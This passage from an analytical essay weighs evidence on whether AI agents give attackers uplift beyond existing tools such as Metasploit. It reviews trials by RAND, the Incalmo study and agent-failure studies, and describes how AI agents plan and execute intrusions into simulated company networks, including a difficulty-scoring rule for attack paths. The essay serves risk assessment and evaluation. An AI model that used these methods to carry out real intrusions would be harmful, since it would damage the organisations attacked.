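The attacker can also use a retry to choose again. An attempt that includes a new choice succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. With three independent attempts, the chance of success is about 0.80 per step and about 18% over eight steps, compared with 3% when the attacker keeps repeating the original choice. Knowing when to abandon an idea is part of planning, and here it makes a large difference even though the first choice is no better.

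The model's weakest assumption is probably that *d* and *e* are separate, since the same technical knowledge can raise both. It also treats all steps as equally hard, allows only one route although real networks usually offer several, and fixes the number of steps, which planning can change. If the first attacker found a route of five steps instead of eight, the chance of success would rise from 4% to 13% with no change in *d* or *e*.

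Whether a given chance of success is good enough also depends on the attacker. An affiliate who doesn't care which company pays can accept 4%, because 100 attempts would yield about four breaches. An AI that made attempts ten times cheaper could help that affiliate more than one that made better choices. A state team targeting one ministry can't spread its attempts across many victims. If both of its probabilities are already 0.95, it succeeds 44% of the time, and raising either one to 1 would bring that to 66%.

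Nobody has measured *d* and *e* in this way for human attackers. Human trials have so far measured success on whole attacks or on single questions. The nearest substitute for the missing measurements is the record of how AI agents fail.

### RAND's trial and its retest

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned one such trial from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. They attempted challenges that together formed three complete attack chains and covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI models included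 OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the trial, AI generally gave no statistically significant uplift in completing the chains, meaning that chance could explain the differences. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, which slowed them down.

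A trial can find no significant difference even when AI helps. Suppose 20% of novices would complete a chain without AI and 38% with it. A trial would need about 95 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but RAND's had only 157 participants across all skill levels. On the harder chains, nearly everyone would fail with or without AI, so the trial couldn't detect an improvement like the one in the invented example above, where better planning raised success from 0.1% to 1%. Even at 1%, the expected number of successes among the 80 or so people who had AI is less than one.

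RAND's summary describes the control groups only as lacking AI access. The 18 points count as uplift over existing tools only if those groups also had the usual attack frameworks and enough time to learn them.

Aguirre and colleagues distinguish "onboarding" uplift from "execution" uplift by when AI helped novices. Onboarding uplift is greatest on the first questions in a chain, where AI gives novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Execution uplift is an equal boost across all the tasks. This distinction doesn't separate help with planning from help with carrying out a plan, because a novice might have needed early help to choose a tool, to type a command correctly, or just to believe that the task was possible.

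RAND soon repeated the challenges with newer AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process hung. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours and AI chatbots, but nearly always failed the harder challenges.

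The retest shows that the first result went out of date within months. Trials with people take time to recruit for, run and analyse, and models change in the meantime. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of such trials. The remedies they describe include standard task libraries and version-tracked testing systems, which should at least make it easier to repeat a trial with a newer model.

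But the retest had no control group and changed two things at once. The models were newer, and the harness let them run commands and read the results, while the earlier participants had to apply a chatbot's advice on the machine themselves. The gain could have come from either change. One model also benefited from progress another model had left on a target, so some of the times and costs may be lower than they would have been from a fresh start.

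The retest is suggestive evidence of uplift over frameworks. People without AI rarely completed the harder chains, so if they had Metasploit and similar tools, Claude Code provided a large uplift beyond those tools. Sperisen and colleagues point out that script kiddies once needed a more skilled programmer's code even for known vulnerabilities, whereas Claude Code can write and run that code on demand. This ability adds more for flaws that lack a reliable Metasploit module, such as those in VulnCheck's ransomware figures, than for flaws that already have one, where another exploit adds little.

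The retest doesn't separate planning from execution either. An agent that completes every challenge must be good at both, so its success can't show which of the two the human participants lacked. A trial to find out would need at least four groups, all with the same frameworks. One would have no AI, one an AI that only advised on the next move, one an AI that only wrote and corrected commands, and one an AI that did both. Nobody seems to have run such a trial, which may be because it would need nearly 400 novices at the illustrative success rates above.

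### From capability to risk

Even a perfect laboratory measurement of uplift wouldn't show how much harm follows. Lukošiūtė and Swanda draw on standard risk assessment, which identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark score identifies a hazard and gives part of the estimate of how often it will occur. It doesn't show whether attackers will adopt the model, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise and gets past defences. The damage depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

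Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate the point with phishing. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent emails cheaply, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group saw attacks drop sharply after March 2023 and attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what held phishers back. In the model above, AI had raised a probability that was already close to 1.

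The example partly supports the argument about frameworks, because a capability adds little when attackers already have a cheap way to do the same thing. It also shows that planning need not be the scarce part, since phishers lacked somewhere to host their pages. However, the figures stop in 2023, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that adoption might be gradual. IT-Online reports more recent signs of adoption. Two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it for lateral movement. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year.

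Test networks may also be too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests that May. AISI cautioned that such results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems. Sperisen and colleagues likewise want tests with defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

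Part of that objection has since weakened. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working on their own, compromised a hardened simulated company network in which AISI had planted no attack path. Models can therefore succeed even when a designer hasn't left a route for them to find. The result doesn't establish how much better they did than a skilled person with frameworks, or how many criminals would use the models.

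Benchmarks can also understate risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that each benchmark tests a model in a particular harness, and attackers might build a better harness. RAND's retest suggests how much results can change when both the model and the harness improve.

### Baselines in company safety frameworks

Several AI companies have published safety policies that state which AI capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the policies' wording on cyberattacks as of January 2026. Few of the thresholds name existing tools as the baseline.

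| Company | Wording of the cyber threshold | Baseline in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" | Public research and tools |
| Microsoft | "meaningful uplift to a low- to medium-skilled actor's ability" | None named |
| Google | "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks" | None named |
| OpenAI | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None named |
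| Meta | "for significantly less than cost of services on black market" | Criminal market prices |

Amazon's wording is closest to the definition of uplift used here. It also specifies the attacker, a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon for not defining how much uplift counts as "material". Amazon's threshold also concerns finding new, valuable vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation, the tasks packaged tools help with least.

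Meta's baseline is unusual and fairly practical. Criminals can hire people as well as download software, so a model that does what a hired hacker does for the same price changes little. Comparing prices also accounts for paid tools and stolen access, which a baseline of "publicly available" tools might leave out.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a type of risk only if it is "net new", meaning that the same attacker couldn't cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with existing tools, for example those of 2021. The threshold for biological and chemical weapons repeats the 2021 baseline, but the cyber threshold doesn't. The word "bottlenecks" in the cyber threshold partly serves as a baseline, since a model that only duplicates Metasploit removes no bottleneck.

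A baseline fixed at 2021 would include a good deal of automation, because Metasploit, Impacket, BloodHound and Cobalt Strike all existed then. But it would leave out everything added since, including Metasploit's newer modules, and so would credit AI with some of what newer free tools can do. A baseline of current tools could give AI too little credit, because developers may have used AI to write them.

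OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, comes closer to a comparison with existing tools. Its lowest cyber tier includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and its middle tier requires "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". These definitions may change, at least in the older *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising that policy after its Astra model came close to the critical cyber threshold.

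The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. For novel weapons, a footnote sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the comparison is between newer and older AI. An earlier version of the policy described a cyber capability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, but did not name the tools attackers already had.

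Jackson and colleagues argue that many of the industry's thresholds rest on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios that are only weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. They propose using Bayesian networks instead, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that evaluators can update as evidence arrives. One part might represent the chance that criminals adopt a model, and another the chance that an attack then succeeds. Such a network could treat planning and execution separately if there were data for each, whereas the current thresholds mostly combine them. OpenAI's critical threshold, for instance, includes a model that can "devise and execute" new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal.

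## Could earlier language models operate the frameworks without command-level skill?

The argument about attack frameworks assumes that a language model can operate them. Singer and colleagues came closest to testing this, using models released between early 2024 and mid-2025. The newest were Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Sonnet 4 had to write shell commands on a machine stocked with standard hacking tools, it reached a target in 3 of 40 simulated company networks. When it could instead give goals to Incalmo, a system that translates them into commands, it reached a target in 37 of the 40.

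Sonnet 4.5 later succeeded without Incalmo's task layer, so these figures describe one generation of models. They still matter because Singer and colleagues also tested which parts of Incalmo the models had needed.

### The test networks

Each network had 22 to 50 machines. The researchers designed ten of the networks by hand, using published network layouts and reports of real attacks. One copied Equifax's network and had two vulnerable web servers, one of which stored the passwords to 48 databases. Another imitated the network of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company that was breached. A program generated the other 30. For each, it randomly created two to four subnetworks, filled them with machines, and placed flaws and carelessly stored passwords so that there was a route to every target. The targets were data to steal or machines to take over completely.

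Every flaw was publicly known, and nobody defended the networks. Each system had five 75-minute trials per network. Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the system reached at least one target in at least one trial. This standard is generous, since a system with a 20% chance of reaching a target in each trial would succeed on about 67% of the networks (1 − 0.8⁵).

With Incalmo, however, Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five trials on 28 of the 40 networks, so luck explains little of the result. The figure of 37 includes many partial successes. Over the five trials combined, the model reached every target in only 9 networks and at least half the targets in 21. Without Incalmo, it reached at most 24% of the targets in any network.

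The researchers tried four harnesses on the ten hand-designed networks and used the best one for the comparison without Incalmo. Three were existing systems, and the researchers wrote the fourth with an expert at a leading AI company. In all four, a model proposes shell commands and reads the results, although one, PentestGPT, needs a person to type the commands in.

The models made progress only with the researchers' own harness. Sonnet 4 used it to steal data from one database server in the Equifax copy. Both Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also used it to take some data from a "chain" network, in which each machine holds a password to another. The study did not include OpenAI's reasoning models, such as GPT-5, because the company's safeguards stopped them from carrying out attacks, so some of the strongest models of the time went untested.

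### From a goal to a series of actions

Incalmo accepts five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges on a machine, searching a machine for useful information, and copying data out. The model writes a short program that lists the tasks to run and may include a loop such as "scan every external network". Five programs that contain no AI then turn the tasks into commands.

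When the model orders a move to a server, the program for that task looks up the server's known flaws and the compromised machines that can reach it. It then searches Incalmo's own library of exploits, or optionally Metasploit's, for one that matches, and runs it. If the exploit works, Incalmo installs remote-control software on the server and reports back to the model. The model doesn't have to choose a module, fill in the settings or decide on a payload, all of which a Metasploit operator has to do.

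Incalmo also keeps a database of the machines, flaws and passwords found so far, which the model can query instead of keeping everything in its prompt. A route finder searches the database and suggests possible paths to a target. Unlike the older attack graphs, it doesn't need a complete map, because it works with whatever the intruder has discovered and updates as the attack goes on. Incalmo also has its own command-and-control server, which uses some of Caldera's code.

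Singer and colleagues describe one run on the Equifax copy. Sonnet 4 ordered a scan, which found the two vulnerable web servers. It took over one, reached a dead end, and then tried the other. There it ordered a search that found the passwords, which it used to get into the databases. When it ordered the theft of the data, Incalmo determined that the files had to leave through a web server. Emptying all 48 databases can take as little as 54 minutes.

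Sonnet 4 thus made most of the choices that had made the real breach so large. It tried a second server, looked for passwords and used them elsewhere. But software did part of the planning by choosing the exploits and the route for the stolen data.

### Why the models failed at the shell

Singer and colleagues compared the logs of the failed attacks with solutions they had written by hand. They give detailed figures only for their own harness on the two networks where it did best, the Equifax copy and the chain.

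Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of the tasks were irrelevant. For example, the models tried to guess passwords by brute force or attacked services that had no exploitable flaw. They also used incorrect commands in 6–41% of tasks, which the paper's main text describes as a share of the relevant tasks but a figure caption describes as a share of all tasks.

The model's success rate at well-chosen tasks depends heavily on whether the error rate is a share of the relevant tasks or of all tasks. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, of which 50 are irrelevant, and the error rate is 40%. If that is 40% of the relevant tasks, 20 go wrong and 30 work, so the model carries out a well-chosen task correctly 60% of the time, which is slightly more often than it chooses a relevant one. If it is 40% of all tasks, 40 go wrong and only 10 work, so the success rate is 20% and execution is by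 far the bigger problem.

The tasks counted as irrelevant probably include some sensible decisions. The researchers counted a task as irrelevant if its command and machine didn't appear in their solution, and then checked by hand for other solutions. But an intruder who doesn't know the network has to try some things that turn out not to help, as Sonnet 4 did with the first web server in its successful run.

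Some failures involved both a poor choice of method and poor execution. In one case, Sonnet 4 tried to write a complicated exploit for the Struts flaw and got the code wrong, although ready-made exploits had existed since 2017. A model with better judgement about tools would have needed less command-level skill. In one of the other harnesses, Sonnet 4 found the web servers, tried three unrelated exploits without first looking for a flaw, and gave up.

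When an exploit did work, Sonnet 4 often ran it again for every new command instead of installing remote-control software. Rerunning the exploit became less reliable with each machine in the chain. The models' prompts also filled up with the output of earlier commands. In one run, 108 commands left about 158,000 characters in the prompt, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command. Singer and colleagues think the accumulated output made it harder for the models to keep to a plan, which would mean that clumsy execution caused some of the bad planning.

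Caldera has a library of more than 1,000 ready-made actions. Singer and colleagues tried several of its methods for choosing among them without a language model, and it was largely unable to attack the ten hand-designed networks. Only the most exhaustive method made any progress, and the software frequently attacked the machine it was running on. A large library was therefore not enough without a good way of choosing actions from it. However, despite its size, the library may have lacked the particular exploits these networks required.

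### Removing parts of Incalmo

The researchers removed or replaced parts of Incalmo and reran the attacks, mostly on the ten hand-designed networks, to find out what had made the difference.

| Set-up | Models | Networks where the model reached a target |
|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | Ten | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Model can't use the database or the route finder | Several | 1 to 5 fewer than with full Incalmo |
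| 19 low-level actions in place of the five tasks | Ten | 0 of 10 for every model |
| A language model in place of all five task programs | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |
| A language model in place of the program for moving between machines | Sonnet 3.5 | 3 of 3 |

#### Nineteen actions instead of five tasks

The 19 actions included reading a file and exploiting Apache Struts. They matched the library that Incalmo's own programs use, so the models didn't have to write exploit code. The models also still had the database and the route finder. Yet none of the ten models reached a target in any of the ten networks.

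Singer and colleagues don't analyse where these runs failed. One likely reason they failed is that smaller actions require more decisions. Suppose an attack takes five tasks of four actions each, the model gets each decision right 90% of the time, and a single wrong decision makes the attack fail. The model's chance of success is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, if it chooses only the tasks, but 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, if it chooses every action. Packaging attacks as whole tasks therefore makes planning easier as well as execution.

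#### Language models as task programs

In another experiment, the model that planned the attack still assigned tasks, but a second language model had to carry them out by writing commands. With Sonnet 3.5 in both roles, the system failed on all three networks the researchers tried. They saw similar results with Sonnet 4. To save money, they allowed only ten exchanges per task, which may have cut off some attempts that would have worked.

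Replacing the programs one at a time gave better results. When Sonnet 3.5 wrote the commands for moving between machines and ordinary programs did everything else, the system reached targets in all three networks. Moving between machines usually means running an exploit, which is one of the more technically difficult steps, but Sonnet 3.5 could evidently do it when dependable programs handled the other steps. Singer and colleagues also thought that language models showed promise at scanning, gaining privileges and copying data out, but they did not list searching for files and passwords.

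#### Small models

With full Incalmo, small, cheap models together reached a target in nine of the ten networks, compared with two for the larger models writing shell commands. Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 stole the data from every database in the Equifax copy, where the much larger Sonnet 4 had stolen data from only one server by writing commands. But Haiku 3.5 didn't plan efficiently. In one trial it wasted 35 minutes by infecting all 15 external web servers twice. Against an active defender, that mistake might have set the attack back much further.

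### Packaged modules were not enough

These results count against the argument's second premise, at least for models up to mid-2025. Free tools were available on the attacking machine, but the models couldn't use them to get through a company network. They failed even when the researchers packaged the exploits and cut their choices to 19 actions. They succeeded only when they could specify a goal and software worked out the details.

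But the results also support part of the argument. Sonnet 4's ability to plan an attack hardly showed at the shell and became obvious once Incalmo took over execution. An evaluator who tested it only at the shell would have recorded 3 successes in 40 and might have concluded that it couldn't plan, which would have been wrong for any attacker with a system like Incalmo.

Such a system also only has to be written once. Incalmo contains about 8,000 lines of code, and the researchers published it. Somebody needed command-level skill to write it, but later users need much less, as with Metasploit's modules. The danger from this generation of models therefore depended partly on the tools other people had packaged, which a test of the model alone couldn't measure.

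Most of the remaining failures were in planning, which also fits the argument. In the three networks where Sonnet 4 never reached a target with Incalmo, it needed to scan once from outside and again from a machine inside. It didn't seem to understand that a scan from a different place can find different machines. In other networks, the model reached one target and stopped, although it could have used the route finder to get more paths.

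The study doesn't establish that planning by a *language model* was necessary. Incalmo's route finder uses a simple brute-force search and can recommend next steps. The researchers didn't test Incalmo with a fixed rule in place of the model, such as scanning everything, attacking everything vulnerable and searching every compromised machine. Such a rule might have done well, since there were no defenders to notice it. Caldera's poor result suggests otherwise, but Caldera had different actions available. The models did some planning of their own, since they still reached targets in some networks without the route finder.

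The 19 actions may have been harder to use than Metasploit. They belonged to a new system that models had to learn from a prompt, while Metasploit tutorials may have appeared thousands of times in training. But Metasploit has thousands of modules, each with settings that a model can get wrong. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of module-level packaging failed, and models might have done better or worse with a well-documented framework.

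Finally, the same team built both the networks and the tools. In its summary of an earlier version with ten networks, Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind and that an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks. In that version, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. When the library always contains a suitable exploit, execution looks easier than it would be in a company with unusual software. The figure of 37 in 40 is best read as measuring how well models plan when someone has already built the tools to carry out the plan.

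### Earlier trials with the real tools

Smaller experiments had already tested models with Metasploit, Impacket and BloodHound themselves. None involved an attack as long as those in Singer and colleagues' study, but they give a better idea of which parts of the tools the models had trouble using.

#### Metasploit in 2023

The agent that Moskal and colleagues built ran on GPT-3.5 and attacked a practice machine that is vulnerable by design. In one experiment, they exposed one service at a time and gave the model ten tries at each of ten services. It broke in on 51 of the 100 tries. Only 12 tries failed because of syntax errors, mostly because the model gave the wrong location for a module in Metasploit's folders. In 34 it recommended the wrong action, and in 3 the commands ran but gave no access. (Ten of the wrong actions were against a service that had no flaw to exploit.)

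Even GPT-3.5 could usually write Metasploit commands correctly. Its bigger problem was choosing what to do, and it often repeated the same useless action. It broke into six of the services in at least six out of ten attempts each, but it never succeeded where the weakness was a poor password or a faulty web page.

The agent was least reliable after the break-in. When it looked for files to steal, it wrote commands with placeholders instead of folder names. The researchers had to limit it to files that every Linux machine has. In their demonstration, it packed these files into an archive but failed to send them back.

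The practice machine was also unusually easy to attack. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, published a year later, a model attacked a Windows machine from Kali, the testing toolkit that includes Metasploit. Across 85 runs, the model was good at finding open services but couldn't use them to get in.

#### Impacket and Active Directory

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) split the work between two models. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, kept a written plan and chose the next task. The cheaper GPT-4o turned that task into commands and ran them on a Kali machine. The target was a public practice network with five Windows servers and simulated users, and the attacker started inside it.

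Across six two-hour runs, 35.9% of the commands were invalid (range 27.5% to 45.7%). The models left out required settings, invented settings that didn't exist, or supplied values in the wrong format, even though the prompt included advice about some of the tools. They had particular trouble with Impacket. Six of its scripts were among the 15 most-used commands, and 96 of the 174 calls to them, or about 55%, were invalid. Calls to the script that runs commands on a remote machine failed about 70% of the time, compared with about 10% for the script that extracts stored passwords.

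Yet every run took over at least one user account, and the six runs together took over five different ones. Happe and Cito attribute this mainly to self-repair. When a command failed with a clear error message, GPT-4o could usually correct it, and if it couldn't, o1 often suggested another approach. But when the error message was misleading, every retry could fail. Many security tools report a network problem when the password is wrong, which left GPT-4o without the information it needed to fix the command.

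This seems more favorable to the second premise than Incalmo's results, but the goal was also easier. The attacker had to take over only one account rather than control the whole network, and errors have less chance to accumulate in an attack with fewer steps.

The study also raises doubts about whether models of this period could already plan. In Happe and Cito's early tests, attacks with several steps failed when GPT-4o replaced o1 in updating the plan. Even o1's instructions to GPT-4o often left out necessary information, such as the scrambled version of a password that GPT-4o was supposed to crack. With Incalmo, GPT-4o could plan well enough to reach targets in most of the networks. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Incalmo made planning easy enough for a weaker model.

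In the final version of the study, Happe and Cito tested five model set-ups and still found robust self-correction and a loss of information between planner and executor. Their replication report, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026), lists open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba among the five.

#### OCCULT and BloodHound

One of the tests Kouremetis and colleagues ran in MITRE's OCCULT project checked whether models could match BloodHound's analysis of an Active Directory network. According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B identified 52.5% of the high-value targets, such as domain administrators. It scored 35% on a harder question about which users with a certain weakness had the most privileges.

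In *Toward Human-Aware Active Directory Defense with Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Nguyen and Vu tested Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, on ten of OCCULT's questions. The model had to turn each question into a query for a database like BloodHound's. The marking was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained at least half of the right items. About 80% of the queries ran, but only 34% gave a correct answer. After extra training on 2,768 examples, 94% ran and 42% gave a correct answer.

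The extra training thus fixed most of the syntax errors but far fewer of the errors in meaning. When asked for domain administrators, for example, the model sometimes searched for names containing those words instead of following group memberships, so it could miss people who belonged through another group. Such an error is harder to repair than the invalid commands in Happe and Cito's trials, because the query runs normally and returns a plausible list. A count of invalid commands can therefore understate how often execution goes wrong.

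Cyber Security News reports that in OCCULT's simulated attacks, Llama 3.1 70B reached its objective in 8 steps and Command R+ in 34. Singer and colleagues compare OCCULT's approach to their own version with 19 low-level actions, in which every model failed. The outcomes may differ because the goal in OCCULT's scenario was to spread through a network with one particular technique, while Singer and colleagues' models had to find their own route to a target.

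Since BloodHound is free, a model that only matched it would provide little uplift. Knowing whether a model can run BloodHound and act on the results would be more useful. The models in Happe and Cito's study rarely tried to use it. In one case, the models collected BloodHound's data but couldn't open its graphical display, so GPT-4o installed a text tool and read the raw files.

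## When AI agents fail, is it at choosing or at executing?

In Singer and colleagues' logs, models working at the shell chose irrelevant tasks and also got commands wrong. Which error is more common matters to the argument about frameworks, because better tools can prevent faulty commands but can't make irrelevant tasks useful. Two studies from 2026 tried to settle this by classifying the weaknesses of several agents. One found that planning and memory failures outnumbered tooling failures. In the other, which type was more common depended on the scenario and on how much of the plan the model had received.

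### Two hundred failed runs

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five AI hacking agents on three sets of targets. The easiest set has 104 web security challenges, which typically take one to three steps. The next has 13 practice machines that the agent must take over completely. The hardest is the five-server Active Directory network that Happe and Cito had used, where a successful attack takes five to ten linked steps. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.

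Two researchers then read the records of 200 failed runs, 40 from each agent. They called a failure a *capability gap* if the agent described the right approach but lacked the tool, got the command wrong or misread the output. They called it a *complexity barrier* if the agent had used its tools successfully earlier in the run but went about the attack badly.

| Group | Failure | Share of the 200 runs |
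|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (42%) | Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% |
| Capability gap | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Complexity barrier (58%) | Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Complexity barrier | Committing too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Complexity barrier | Gathering information without ever moving on to an attack | 12% |
| Complexity barrier | Failing to link the stages into a whole attack | 12% |

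The groups correspond only roughly to execution and planning. An agent that lacks knowledge may choose badly, and one that forgets a password it found an hour ago has a memory problem rather than poor judgement.

The mix of failures depended heavily on how long the attack was. Capability gaps made up 68% of the failures on the short web challenges, while complexity barriers made up 79% on the Active Directory network. This seems to support the argument about frameworks, since real intrusions are long.

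In the simple model with two probabilities, longer attacks alone wouldn't raise the share of failures caused by bad choices from 32% to 79%. If an agent chooses well 90% of the time and executes correctly 90% of the time, each step fails 19% of the time. Bad choices account for 10 of those 19 points, or about 53% of failures, whether the attack has two steps or ten. For the share to rise, either planning must become harder at each step as the attack grows, or the two kinds of target must differ in some other way. Both are plausible. Planning could become harder because an agent on its eighth step has more findings to remember and more machines to choose from.

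The sorting rule may also exaggerate the shift. Deng and colleagues took earlier successes with tools as evidence that an agent had the tools and knowledge it needed. A long run has more chances to include such a success, so its failure is more likely to be classified as a planning failure. But an agent that ran a network scan correctly may still be unable to use Impacket.

### What better tools and better planning repaired

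Changing an agent and running it again is a better test of why it failed than labeling the failure, since a label is only an opinion about the cause. Deng and colleagues ran several such tests. They first gave PentestGPT, an older agent, the tool documentation and instructions it had lacked, and its success rate on the web challenges rose from 27% to 38%.

They then built a new agent, PentestGPT v2, and added its parts one at a time. These results are for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

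| Set-up | Web challenges solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Active Directory servers taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell access only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty-aware planning as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With a separate memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer covers 38 security tools, including Metasploit, Impacket and BloodHound. It checks the agent's settings before a tool runs and converts the output into a standard form. It also has ready-made combinations of tools and a searchable library of documentation and known attacks. The layer is close to the module level. It helped a good deal on short tasks but did not improve results by itself on the Active Directory network.

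Difficulty-aware planning is meant to stop an agent from spending its whole budget on a hopeless idea. The agent gives each line of attack a difficulty score between 0 and 1:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

*H* is the estimated number of steps left, scaled against the other lines of attack. *E* is the strength of the evidence so far, *C* is how much of the model's context window is already in use, and *S* is the success rate of earlier attempts on the same line of attack.

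Suppose an idea needs many more steps (*H* = 0.8), has moderate evidence behind it (*E* = 0.4), and has mostly failed so far (*S* = 0.2), while the model's context is 30% full (*C* = 0.3). Its difficulty is 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.64, where the last two terms come from *C* and *S* respectively. Because this is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information instead of attacking. If the difficulty is above 0.8 after several attempts, the agent drops the idea.

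On the 13 practice machines, the new agent changed course after about 5 steps on average, compared with about 12 for the original PentestGPT. Deng and colleagues report that difficulty assessment cut complexity barriers from 58% to 27% and left capability gaps unchanged at 42%. Since 27% and 42% don't add up to 100%, these figures make sense only as shares of the original failures. On that reading, about 31 of every 100 failed runs became successes.

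The complete agent took over four of the five Active Directory servers, while four older agents took over at most two with the same models. It identified the right attack on the fifth server but ran out of tokens (the units of text that models process) before carrying it out. That looks like an execution failure, although an agent that had used fewer tokens on the other servers might have had enough left.

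These repairs are better evidence than the labels, and the two don't match well. The tool layer raised the success rate on web challenges from 54% to 68%, so it fixed 14 of every 46 failures, or about 30%, while the labels imply that tools could fix 68%. The documentation given to the older agent fixed only 11 of every 73, or 15%. The comparison is rough because the models and agents differed, but many of the "capability gaps" probably needed more than tools.

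The measured gain from each repair also depends on the order in which researchers add them. Suppose that, of 100 failed runs, 20 need only better tools, 20 need only better planning, and 60 need both. If researchers add the tools first, the tools fix 20 runs and the planning then fixes 80. If they add the planning first, it fixes 20 and the tools then fix 80. Deng and colleagues added the tools first, so some of the gain attributed to planning may have come from runs that needed both. On the Active Directory network, better planning without the tool layer might also have gained nothing.

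In *MazeRunner*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) doubt PentestGPT v2's results, arguing that it could search the internet and had found published solutions to its targets. They ran it on ten practice machines released in early 2026, told it not to use such solutions, and discarded whatever it did after finding one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 36.2% of the subtasks. Claude Code, which it is built on, completed 34.2% without a special planner.

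Li and colleagues were promoting a rival agent and ran each combination of agent, model and machine only once. Deng and colleagues' agent, running on a different model, completed 10 of 13 new machines in a live contest in 2025. Still, a gain of two percentage points is far smaller than the published results suggest.

### What Cochise gained on Active Directory

Deng and colleagues compared five agents, including Cochise, which Happe and Cito had built to attack Active Directory. Cochise took over one server with GPT-4o and two with each of the newer models. The other agents took over none with GPT-4o and at most one with the newer models. Cochise was unremarkable elsewhere, taking over only 4 of the 13 practice machines with each model.

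Deng and colleagues attribute its lead to built-in functions for common Active Directory attacks and for using BloodHound, and they say better reasoning can't replace these functions. If they are right, the ready-made attacks gained it about one extra server out of five, which is a real improvement but not enough to complete the task.

However, *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes the harness as only a way to run commands on a Linux machine and read the results. Happe and Cito describe the first version as having a standard testing machine, advice on using a few tools, and a list of possible usernames. Even Deng and colleagues' own overview of the agents lists a shell as Cochise's way of using tools. Cochise's lead may therefore have come from the advice, the usernames or the separate planner, so it isn't a safe measure of what packaged attacks add.

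The later version of Cochise also did much better. Happe and Cito ran it five times each with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Every run took over at least one of the network's three domains (separately managed groups of users and machines), and three of the five runs with each model took over all three. Deng and colleagues had also tested Cochise with Gemini 3 Flash, but recorded only two compromised servers. They used a different version of Cochise and perhaps a different running time. Still, they had concluded that planning failures persist without an architecture designed to address them, whereas Happe and Cito's 630-line harness took over all three domains without a difficulty score.

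### The Canadian study

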